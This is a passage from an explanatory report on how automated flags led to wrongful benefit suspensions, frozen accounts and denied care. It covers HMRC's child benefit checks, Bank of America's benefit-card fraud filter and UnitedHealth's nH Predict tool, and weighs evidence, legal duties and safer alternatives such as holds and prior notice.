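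It found 2,245 of them ineligible, or about 1.1% of the original sample. If the matching missed few emigrants, a match raised the chance that a claimant was ineligible from about 1% to over 50%. That makes a match a far better flag than the bank's in the opening example, where only 8.7% of flags were correct.

| | Pilot, March–December 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
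|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before any enquiry | Moved to the end of the enquiry, then brought forward in a simpler form in late October | Before any enquiry |
| Travel records | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| When payment stopped | As soon as the enquiry opened | As soon as the enquiry opened | After a month without a reply |
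| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches investigated | 54% | 38% | No comparable figure |
| Ineligible, as a share of enquiries | 61% | 38% | Almost half of the first 650 closed |

The timing of the payroll check cannot by itself explain the drop from 54% to 38%, because both figures already count the families whom the check cleared. The National Audit Office also cautions that the two stages are hard to compare. HMRC attributes the drop to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm by telephone, without sending documents, that they lived in the UK. The auditors agree that this probably made eligibility easier to establish. HMRC's payroll check in late October was also less thorough than the pilot's, and its errors favoured the claimant.

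In the pilot, 61% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were ineligible, compared with 38% in the first rollout. In the rollout, HMRC ran the payroll check only after suspending claims, and it then cleared 5,327 of them. Running the check first would have reduced the number of suspended claims from 23,794 to 18,467, of which 9,010, or 49%, would have been ineligible. On this rough calculation, delaying the check accounts for a little under half of the fall in the ineligible share. The easier standard of proof, the longer period of travel records and any other differences between the stages account for the rest.

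Restoring the payroll check would also have failed to prevent most of the wrongful suspensions. By April 2026 HMRC had found 14,156 of the suspended families eligible. The check would have spared 5,327 of them, but the other 8,829 would still have lost their payments until they proved they were eligible. HMRC cannot use payroll records to clear parents who are self-employed or live on benefits, and even the pilot, which used the full check, stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families.

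The longer, five-year period of travel records was an accident, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. It had been watching the share of claimants whom the Home Office matched, and that share stayed about the same even though the matching was picking up trips from years before. One claimant, Simon Pilbrow, lost his payments over a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023. Some flags concerned children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence. An AI agent that reads another organisation's flags could miss a change like this, since the number of flags can stay steady while their meaning changes.

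### Why HMRC dropped the payroll check

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people experienced in tax credits and compliance work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading a payroll record takes some judgment. For example, a company pension can look like a wage, and a company director may be on a UK payroll while living abroad. HMRC decided this was too hard for inexperienced staff to do at the start and moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, by which time the family had lost its payments.

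Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC told the auditors that the staff had "felt empowered" to make it at their level. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. At the January hearing, the chair of the Treasury Committee asked whether anyone had modelled the consequences. Marks replied that the effect had been inadvertent and that staff had wrongly judged that the change would make no material difference.

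In the pilot, the payroll check cleared about one in eight of the matches investigated. At that rate, a rollout of 23,794 cases without the check could be expected to suspend child benefit for roughly 3,000 additional families who had jobs in the UK. The actual number was higher, but the expected 3,000 should have been enough to stop the change.

The cross-government board that reviews this kind of data sharing did not catch the problem either. HMRC showed the board the pilot results in April, decided in May to move the payroll check, which was the pilot's main safeguard, and asked the board in June to support a wider rollout. HMRC did not mention the change, and the board recommended the rollout based on the pilot. The rules did not require HMRC to disclose the change, because they covered changes made during the pilot and left internal procedures to HMRC. The board told the auditors that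 it would have expected to hear about a major change.

HMRC solved the staffing problem by training the temporary staff in late October to do a simplified payroll check. By mid-November they had gone through the open cases. The National Audit Office recommends that when HMRC cannot staff a scheme as planned, it should reassess the risks and decide again whether to go ahead.

HMRC also told the auditors that it had made no automated decisions, because a member of staff manually suspended each payment. But the checks that remained at the start screened out only government employees posted abroad, dead claimants, people no longer receiving the benefit and people already under enquiry. For everyone else, the person suspending the payment had little information besides the match, so the manual step was not a meaningful review.

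### Stopping the money before asking

Families learned of the enquiry from a letter saying that their payments had already stopped, and they had a month to reply. Parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) received a 14-page form with 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. Staff had found in the pilot that they needed more information about people whose right to the benefit came from the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but they sent the long form to everyone who had travelled to these countries, including British parents who had gone on holiday.

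HMRC believes most of the families received this version, although it could not extract the number from its records. It had not tested the form or shown it to its own customer service specialists, and its assessment beforehand had predicted a "small additional administrational burden". Twenty-seven of the questions were about the claimant's partner, and 14 were about "habitual residency". Claimants also had to send tickets for the return journey, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. A parent who had never taken the flight had no return ticket to send, and other parents had to wait for a school or a doctor's surgery to write to them.

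HMRC did not measure how many eligible people gave up or answered late because of the form. It gave everyone four more weeks and in late October began accepting confirmation by telephone.

Stopping payment first had some logic. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes the argument, from an internal document of November 2025, that a suspension would prompt people to get in touch. It probably did. Tina Pearson, for example, took the letter for a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive. In Michigan, silence was weak evidence of fraud because the claimant might never have seen the questionnaire. A family living in the UK is much more likely to notice a missing payment, so silence after a suspension is better evidence that the family has left.

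HMRC seems to have relied heavily on that evidence. Its count of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. In January, Marks had said that in the enquiries still open, the claimant had not responded to letters or calls and was "deemed to have left the country". According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, people overturned about 14% of the pilot's ineligibility findings on appeal. In the first rollout, the ineligible count fell to 9,300 by July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

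The 2026 procedure provides the same evidence with much less harm to eligible families. HMRC writes first and waits a month. It suspends payment only if the family does not reply, and then allows another month before it ends the claim. HMRC can still identify people who have left the UK by their silence after the money stops, and a family that answers the letter satisfactorily does not lose a payment.

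The extra month costs HMRC very little. At 2026–27 rates, a family with the average number of children receives about £171 a month, so paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would cost about £1.6 million, some of which HMRC could try to recover. By contrast, stopping payments immediately withheld about £2.5 million a month from eligible families.

HMRC saw the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims as confirming its decision to suspend immediately. But the choice was between suspending now and suspending in a month, so *L*, the loss from not acting on a correct flag, was only a month's benefit, not the whole overpayment. With *L* that small, even a flag that is right 61% of the time may not justify suspending payments before asking the claimant.

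### How the problem came to light

HMRC began the rollout slowly, opening between 200 and 450 enquiries a week for seven weeks, about 2,000 in all. It sped up sharply from mid-September, tracking how many claims it found ineligible and how much money it saved, but it had no target or direct measure for how claimants were faring.

Calls rose from about 400 in the week of 22 September to more than 2,100 in the week of 13 October, when HMRC realised that it needed to act. The following week it opened 5,240 new enquiries, the most of any week, and it stopped opening them at the end of October. Formal complaints, which HMRC counted only for the benefit as a whole, had not increased. People whose money has just stopped evidently call before they complain. Because they had a month to reply, HMRC suspended thousands of payments before it had answers from people suspended earlier.

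### How many families were wrongly suspended

Published counts of the eligible families range from about 3,700 to 17,000. They differ mostly because HMRC counted at different times and made an error in its early figures.

| Count of eligible families | Date or source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,673 | End of October 2025 | Early count, since corrected to about 2,500 |
| 14,994, reported as "about 15,000" | End of November 2025 | Early count, since corrected to about 10,800 |
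| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | Early count, since corrected to about 12,800 |
| About 13,700 | End of February 2026 | Corrected count, with about 500 enquiries open |
| "Over 8,000" | National Audit Office press release, June 2026 | Apparently only the 8,829 families cleared through an enquiry |
| 14,156 | National Audit Office report, as of April 2026 | Those 8,829 plus the 5,327 cleared by the late payroll check |
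| About 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | Latest count, with about 100 enquiries open |

The early counts wrongly included cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its March 2026 letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The 15,000 figure was therefore too high when ministers gave it to Parliament, though the true total later came close to it.

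The figure of "over 8,000" in the National Audit Office press release undercounts the people affected, because HMRC had also suspended payments to the 5,327 families cleared by the payroll check and resumed them only afterwards. The best figure is the latest, about 14,400, or 61% of the closed cases. It may include a few people who had left the UK but said otherwise on the telephone.

### Savings, costs and the second rollout

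HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than two and a half years of payments for a family with two children, so the estimate must cover much more than one year's benefit. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year. Based on the pilot, it had forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent. The government usually expects at least £3 from work of this kind.

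HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for every enquiry. It repaid the missed benefit to the families it found eligible and apologised. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families received compensation. HMRC cited the small sum as a sign that claimants' experience had not been so bad, but it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and it told the auditors that payments depended largely on complaints. HMRC could not say how long families had waited for their money on average, so nobody can work out the full cost to them.

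The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods like this, provided it manages the risks. The figures support this advice, since the matching found thousands of people whom HMRC should not have been paying, and giving a month's notice would have reduced the estimated savings by less than 3%.

HMRC began the second rollout in March 2026 at 50 new enquiries a week, with a separate team checking how every case was handled. It reinstated the payroll check at the start, shortened the form to 15 questions and cut the evidence required from four items to two. It also excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. As described, that exclusion would not cover Maria, who flew from Belfast to Italy. However, she would now have a month to explain before losing any money.

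By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% includes the families whom a payroll check would have removed, and without them the first rollout's rate was also about half. The improvement so far is roughly what the restored check would produce by itself. The final rate may be higher, because HMRC closed the eligible cases first in the first rollout. Only 8% of closed cases were ineligible at the end of December, and 41% were by the end of February. Marks did not say how many eligible families had lost payments under the new procedure, which would be the better test of it.

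He did say the scheme would save less than the roughly £350 million forecast in 2024. HMRC is considering using a longer period of travel records to make up some of the difference, this time with safeguards against opening enquiries into absences that ended before the family claimed the benefit.

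## Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

In September 2020, Bank of America began treating some customers' reports of theft as evidence that the customers themselves were committing fraud. These customers received unemployment benefits on the bank's prepaid debit cards. When a customer reported that a stranger had withdrawn her money from a cash machine, an automated filter rejected the claim. For most of the next six months, the bank also froze the accounts of customers whose claims were rejected this way. Unlike HMRC's flags, which at least came from separate travel records, these flags came from the customers' own complaints. The filter was a short set of fixed rules, not an AI agent.

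The main public account is the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. California cardholders have also sued the bank. In their case, the *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California adds details from the bank's witnesses and from nine cardholders' sworn statements.

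### What the filter looked at

The bank had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment and other benefits through prepaid cards. Until late September 2020, it investigated when a cardholder disputed a withdrawal. Staff could compare the ATM's location with where the cardholder lived and usually spent money, watch camera footage if the bank owned the ATM, and contact the cardholder for more information.

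Claims surged that summer, and on September 28 the bank switched to the filter. If a claim met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred. The first indicator covered transactions made with a PIN where the customer said someone else had obtained the PIN. Withdrawing cash requires a PIN, so disputing a cash withdrawal was enough to trigger the filter. The second indicator is redacted in the public version of the court's order.

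A filter that flags every disputed cash withdrawal can't separate honest claims from false ones. If 30% of those claims were false, 30% of the flags would be right, and the bank would know no more than before it ran the filter. A correct PIN is some evidence that the cardholder made the withdrawal, but thieves who copy cards often capture the PIN too. These cards were also easy to copy because they had only magnetic stripes, although the bank had been putting chips in its other debit cards since 2014.

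Lindsay McClure got a text on November 30, 2020 about a $1,003 withdrawal in Los Angeles while she was in El Cajon, about 127 miles away. She reported it the next morning, and a bank representative told her a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days. The bank rejected her claim in a letter dated the following day. Michael Willrich was in San Diego when someone used his card in Washington State, more than 1,200 miles away. The bank also rejected his claim in one business day, and he says a representative later told him no human had looked at it.

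Distance is the kind of evidence the bank used to consider, though it doesn't prove that a claim is honest, since a cardholder can give the card to an accomplice.

The bank also ran the filter on claims it had already investigated and paid. Kuang Ting Chong had disputed a $1,000 withdrawal in July 2020, and on September 2 the bank told him it had finished investigating and his refund was permanent. On October 4 it took the money back. His balance became negative, and his new benefit payments went towards the debt. The filter used very little information, but the bank let it override more thorough investigations and reversed more than 11,000 refunds to California cardholders.

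### What the law required

Regulation E is the federal rule that sets out what banks must do under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects consumers who move money electronically. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a bank must promptly investigate a customer's report of an unauthorized withdrawal and normally decide within 10 business days. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days, but it must first credit her account with the disputed amount, less $50 at most, and let her spend the money while it investigates.

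The bank gets more time in some cases. For an account that received its first deposit less than 30 days before the disputed transaction, the bank has 20 business days before it must provide the credit, and 90 days in all. The 90-day limit also applies to card purchases in shops and to transactions outside the country. If the bank rejects a claim, it must explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, give her copies of the documents it relied on.

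Like a hold, the temporary credit gives the bank time to check, but under Regulation E the bank, rather than the customer, goes without the money after the first 10 days.

A bank must investigate a claim before rejecting it, though it can refund one without investigating. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that the bank also has the burden of proving that the customer authorized the transaction, so she gets her money back if the evidence is inconclusive. The filter reversed this default, because the bank rejected claims without any evidence about the particular withdrawal.

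Under Regulation E, a bank's own records can be enough to investigate a claim, but the bank must look beyond the payment instructions when other information about the account could help. The official commentary suggests comparing the location of the transaction with the customer's home and usual area, which is one of the checks Bank of America had stopped making.

Sonbuchner (2025) writes in *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* that a bank generally cannot take back a credit after telling the customer it is final, even if the bank later learns that she authorized the transaction.

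### Getting an account back

A frozen account could neither pay out money nor receive new benefits. In its rejection letters to California cardholders, the bank accused them of fraud or suspicious activity but did not mention the freeze. From December 2020, the bank sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, though some customers never got one. McClure found out when a drive-through declined her card.

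Until March 18, 2021, the bank generally told Californians to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department. The bank knew, or should have known, that the department could not handle the volume of calls. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank met the department dozens of times that summer but did not tell it about the filter or the freezes beforehand.

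The department had the authority to confirm cardholders' identities but not the time, so sending people there was not a useful way to escalate their cases. It also couldn't determine whether a cardholder had made the withdrawal.

From September to December 2020, customers who called the bank waited more than an hour on average to reach the only division that could take a claim. They could not file one online or in a branch. Azuri Moon spent about 11 hours on the phone over four days before he could report $1,800 in stolen benefits. Some representatives wrongly told callers that the state had ordered the freeze. The bank made exceptions for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

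In March 2021 the bank started blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A blocked card was just as unusable, but its owner could get it released by proving her identity directly to the bank. This was closer to a hold, because the bank controlled the check that ended it. The bank still rejected claims based on the filter alone until a court injunction stopped it on June 8, 2021.

### How many people, and what the bank paid

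The CFPB found that the bank had rejected claims from more than 100,000 cardholders based solely on the filter. The agency counted about 188,000 rejected claims from people it considered wrongly refused. It did not publish the total number of claims the filter rejected or how much fraud the filter stopped, so nobody can calculate the filter's precision from the order or compare that precision with Michigan's 85% reversal rate.

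Some people went weeks or months without their benefits. The CFPB lists late fees, missed utility bills, evictions, foreclosures and car repossessions among the results.

The bank paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, announced another $125 million penalty the same day. Together the penalties come to about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims.

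The CFPB's order also required the bank to refund the withdrawals it had wrongly refused to cover, pay each affected customer a lump sum for the harm done by the freeze or block, and offer anyone with larger losses an individual review run by an independent administrator. The order set no total, but the CFPB expected redress to reach hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Wealth Advisor. American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* reports that the bank has since told the court that everyone in the lawsuit has received the full amount of their claim. The review process was still running in October 2024, more than two years after the orders.

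For these benefit cards, the CFPB prohibited the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an account *solely* because of an automated fraud filter. The bank must consider all the relevant information, including its own records. The 2021 injunction was stricter because it barred the bank from considering the filter's results at all when investigating a claim. The CFPB's version makes more sense when a flag carries some information, since the bank can use it to choose which claims to investigate first, but the difference hardly matters if the filter flags every cash withdrawal.

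### The bank's reasons for acting first

The bank faced a great deal of real fraud. It called the theft of pandemic benefits "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", and one of its witnesses cited the California auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. Criminals claimed benefits in other people's names, and some people withdrew money and then reported it stolen so that the bank would reimburse them. The CFPB acknowledged both problems when it announced the penalties.

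A rise in false claims makes any given claim more likely to be false only if true claims rise more slowly. Thieves were also stealing from honest cardholders, which increased the number of true claims, and the bank could not tell from the filter which kind had risen faster. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, and called this "unmanageable" given the volume. A full review of every account may well have been impossible, but the bank could have automated a comparison of the cash machine's location with the customer's address as easily as it automated the rejections.

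The need to stop theft quickly is a better reason to act before checking. Someone took $1,000 a day from Candace Koole's account for eight days in December 2020, then $760 on the ninth day. Each day of delay can lose more money. But the bank can stop the thief by cancelling the card and sending a new one, without cutting the customer off from her benefits for long. Roland Oosthuizen suspended his own card online as soon as he noticed five withdrawals of $1,000.

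The timing of the freezes also makes them hard to defend as emergency measures. From early October to early December 2020, the bank failed to freeze flagged accounts as it had intended. When it discovered the problem, it froze them together on about December 17, except those with a pending or successful request for reconsideration. The bank froze Moon's account 50 days after rejecting his claim, and it could have used those weeks to check the flags.

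Waiting to decide the claims could lose the bank money. If it did not finish investigating within 10 business days, it had to credit the disputed amount, and a criminal could withdraw it and disappear. The bank could reasonably have put its investigators on the largest and most suspicious claims before that deadline. Instead, it rejected the claims of Koole, McClure, Willrich and Oosthuizen within one business day, when it had nine more business days to check them without paying anything.

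The bank also argues that the lawsuit is flawed because nobody can reliably distinguish "legitimate cardholders" from criminals. If that is still difficult after years of litigation, the filter could not have done it overnight. The bank's point is a reason to have a rule for unclear cases, and Congress had already provided one by putting the burden of proof on the bank.

### When a bank cannot explain itself

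Financial crime law sometimes prevents a bank from telling a customer why it has restricted her account. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, banks must report certain suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not tell the customer they have done so. In the UK, a similar disclosure is an offence called tipping off. These rules keep suspects from learning about an investigation in time to move money or destroy evidence.

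When a bank cannot tell a customer why it suspects her, it is more important to check before acting, if there is time. An honest customer who knew the reason could send a payslip or explain a transfer. Otherwise the bank has to look for that evidence itself, and an AI agent in the same position couldn't count on an appeal to correct its mistakes. In an urgent case, a hold with a fixed end date is safer than a freeze.

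These duties do not explain how Bank of America treated its benefit customers. Its letters told them that it suspected fraud but not that it had frozen their accounts, which they would discover the next time they tried to pay for something. The CFPB's order allowed for real financial crime work by excluding from redress accounts that the bank restricted because of inquiries with law enforcement or a separate legal requirement.

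### Holding one payment or one sum

The UK takes a narrower approach to suspicious outgoing payments. Its Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since October 30 of that year, let a bank delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. The money must normally arrive by the end of the next business day, but a bank with such grounds can wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the instruction. It can delay the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police.

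The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her, unless the law forbids this. It is also liable for interest or charges she incurs because of the delay, so the bank pays for some of the harm from a false flag.

| Action | What the customer cannot use | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's freeze, until March 2021 | The whole account, including new benefits | In California, usually an identity check by the state |
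| Bank of America's block, from March 2021 | The card, for any transaction | An identity check by the bank |
| Regulation E investigation | The disputed sum, for up to 10 business days in most cases | The bank's decision, or a temporary credit while it investigates |
| UK payment delay | One outgoing payment | The bank's decision, by the fourth business day |

The UK rule would not have stopped the thefts from benefit cards, because cash leaves the machine immediately. It is useful for transfers that the bank can still stop.

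Another option is to freeze only the disputed sum instead of the whole account. In 2025, Thailand froze suspected money-mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money, but the freezes also hit accounts belonging to ordinary traders. The authorities reportedly narrowed the freezes to the disputed sum. A trader who has unknowingly accepted one payment from a criminal then loses access to that payment but can still pay suppliers with the rest of the money in the account.

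The disputed money on the benefit cards was already gone, so the equivalent would have been to withhold only the refund while the bank investigated. McClure would still have been missing $1,003 at first, but she would have kept access to the $229.31 in her account and to her benefits of about $660 every two weeks, or roughly $2,600 over the 55-day freeze.

Freezing a single refund does little if a criminal opened the account in a stolen name, because every benefit payment into it is suspect. In that case, the bank has good reason to restrict the whole account while it checks the owner's identity, provided it can finish the check quickly.

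### Courts and regulators since the orders

In October 2025, Sonbuchner described common violations that Federal Reserve examiners were still finding, including banks rejecting claims without a reasonable investigation. The Fed advises banks to recheck a sample of rejected claims to see whether staff looked at all the relevant records and whether the evidence met the bank's burden of proof. An operator could test an AI agent's decisions in the same way.

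The California lawsuit is heading for trial. In June 2026, the bank asked the court to break up the classes, the groups of cardholders suing together, arguing that new evidence of benefit fraud had made a joint trial impossible (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). Two months later, Judge Gonzalo Curiel rejected most of the bank's separate request to end the case without a trial. Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* reports that more than 100,000 Californians can pursue their claims, including for punitive damages and three times their losses.

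*Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Altshuler Berzon, quotes the judge as finding a genuine dispute over whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression" when it introduced the filter. That leaves the question to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026) reports that most claims in a similar Nevada case can also proceed.

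Regulators have also penalized the bank for doing too little about financial crime. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) concerned unsafe or unsound practices in the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. In October 2026 the Treasury fined it $1.21 billion over its controls against money laundering and breaches of sanctions, as Law360's *BofA Hit With $1.21B In AML, Sanctions Penalties* reports. That fine was more than five times the combined penalties for the benefit cards. The cases involve different conduct, so the fines don't measure how much harm each caused, but a bank that compares them could easily conclude that missing a criminal is more expensive than freezing an honest customer's account.

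A week before that fine, *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reported on Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says that Bank of America suddenly closed his business account, which held about $50,000, and that he still could not get the money 18 months later. He is suing to recover it and to win protections for other customers. His claims don't show that the bank was wrong to suspect him, but checking a flag should take far less than 18 months.

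## UnitedHealth's discharge predictions and denied care

Older Americans who have had a stroke or broken a hip often go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing and rehabilitation. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long these patients will stay. Patients and families suing the company say it used this estimate to set the date it stopped paying. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and that only physicians deny coverage.

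The flag in this case is a forecast of the day by which a patient should be ready for discharge, not a suspicion of fraud. The dispute is about how much checking took place between the forecast and the denial.

### From an estimate to an end date

The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled people. Much of what is known about nH Predict's use comes from a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, which the Association of Health Care Journalists summarized in *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). nH Predict takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and matches her with similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then predicts her needs, length of stay and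 discharge date.

Even a very good estimate of how long a patient will stay will be wrong for many individuals. If it gives the median stay of similar patients, half of them stayed longer. Some past patients will also have left before they recovered because an insurer stopped paying, so the records don't always show how long recovery took.

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only there. To find out whether that is still true on day 17, someone has to check how she is doing that day.

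UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Its subsidiary naviHealth assigns each patient a care coordinator, usually a nurse or a therapist, who uses nH Predict to help choose the dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be in the facility. At a review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician, called a medical director. Coordinators can't deny coverage themselves. If the medical director decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the patient receives a notice saying when coverage will end.

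At naviHealth, a coordinator can keep a patient in the facility on her own authority, but only a physician can end the stay. This arrangement is sensible on paper. In Michigan, by contrast, consultants had proposed requiring examiners to get a manager's approval before disagreeing with the computer.

According to AHCJ's summary, however, naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to 1%. It also directed coordinators to time their reviews so patients could leave on the exact date projected. *Denied by AI*, STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry for the series, adds that employees who did not stay close to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

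For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. The 1% is an overall target, according to the award entry, so a coordinator could presumably let one patient stay a week longer if others left early. But one patient's slow recovery doesn't make the others recover faster, and a coordinator with several slow recoveries at once would have to choose between meeting the target and letting those patients stay as long as they need.

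A target like this also makes the predictions hard to evaluate. If payment stops on the projected date, most patients will leave around then, and the forecast will look accurate. If the company then adds those stays to its database, later forecasts will be based partly on when payment stopped. When STAT's series appeared, NaviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performed.

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, concluding that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, one of the companies besides UnitedHealth that use naviHealth.

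### UnitedHealth's reply

A company spokesperson told STAT that the algorithm "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide for providers and families. According to the court filing, medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks and apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually, without relying on nH Predict. The filing also says that coordinators use the forecasts to arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. Guiding providers and families and preparing for a patient's return home are reasonable uses for an estimated discharge date.

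Even if this account is correct, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. An insurer normally stops covering a stay under way only after a review, so moving the review from day 24 to day 17 lets the insurer stop paying sooner. The earlier review does little harm if the physician looks carefully at the patient's current records, which the forecast did not use. But STAT reported that the physicians deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

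Figures on the timing of denials would help to settle whether physicians judged each patient afresh. If they did, they should often have approved care beyond the projected discharge date, and denials should not have clustered around that date more than patients' recoveries can explain.

The public figures cover a slightly different decision, the refusal to let patients into a facility in the first place. In a July 2026 letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) said that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth in 2020. It also cited federal inspectors' finding that naviHealth refused such care to nursing home residents nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did.

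These figures don't show how much nH Predict contributed, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators have not used the tool for any part of these admission decisions since May 2023, which suggests that they did use it in some way before then, when the denial rate was rising. The company maintains that its physicians never relied on the tool to refuse an admission. According to Senator Blumenthal (2025), other insurers similarly told the subcommittee that such technologies did not have final authority over denials.

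### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, tells the story in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026).

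Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and kept using it even though it knew the results were inaccurate. They also allege that patients who won an appeal would promptly receive another denial, and that the company paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process so that none could reach a court.

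Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) ruled on UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true. Medicare patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because the alleged tactics would have made finishing the process virtually impossible and the delay could cause harm that later payment would not repair.

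He then dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that federal Medicare standards cover, and those standards cover how insurers decide insurance claims. The court therefore could not rule on whether using nH Predict was reasonable, which was the central question in the claims of insurance bad faith and unfair practices.

The two surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions on patients' care. If software made those decisions, the company may have broken its contract and the duty of good faith that goes with it. This is a narrow basis for holding an insurer responsible, because another insurer could avoid such claims by telling customers that software helps to decide, without changing how it treats them.

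*Order* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what nH Predict was designed to achieve, how much the company expected to save on post-acute care by buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board, but it may withhold the program's source code, data and rules. That seems fair in this case, because the pay and discipline records will be better evidence than the code of whether staff felt free to disagree with a prediction.

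The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan who lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the extra premiums that customers paid for a service they did not get. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved, as a defense. The plaintiffs objected that the company had waited too long, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the new defense on September 1, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026).

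By then no court had decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the request to certify the class and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Both dates may change, because in September the court moved an expert deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar class action.

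### What appeals can reveal about errors

The best-known number in the case, a 90% error rate, is an allegation about only the denials that patients appealed. The complaint says that over 90% of those denials were reversed. Potter reports that it also puts the share of patients who appealed at about 0.2%. On those figures, patients would have appealed about two of every 1,000 denials, and the reversal rate would not show whether the other 998 were correct.

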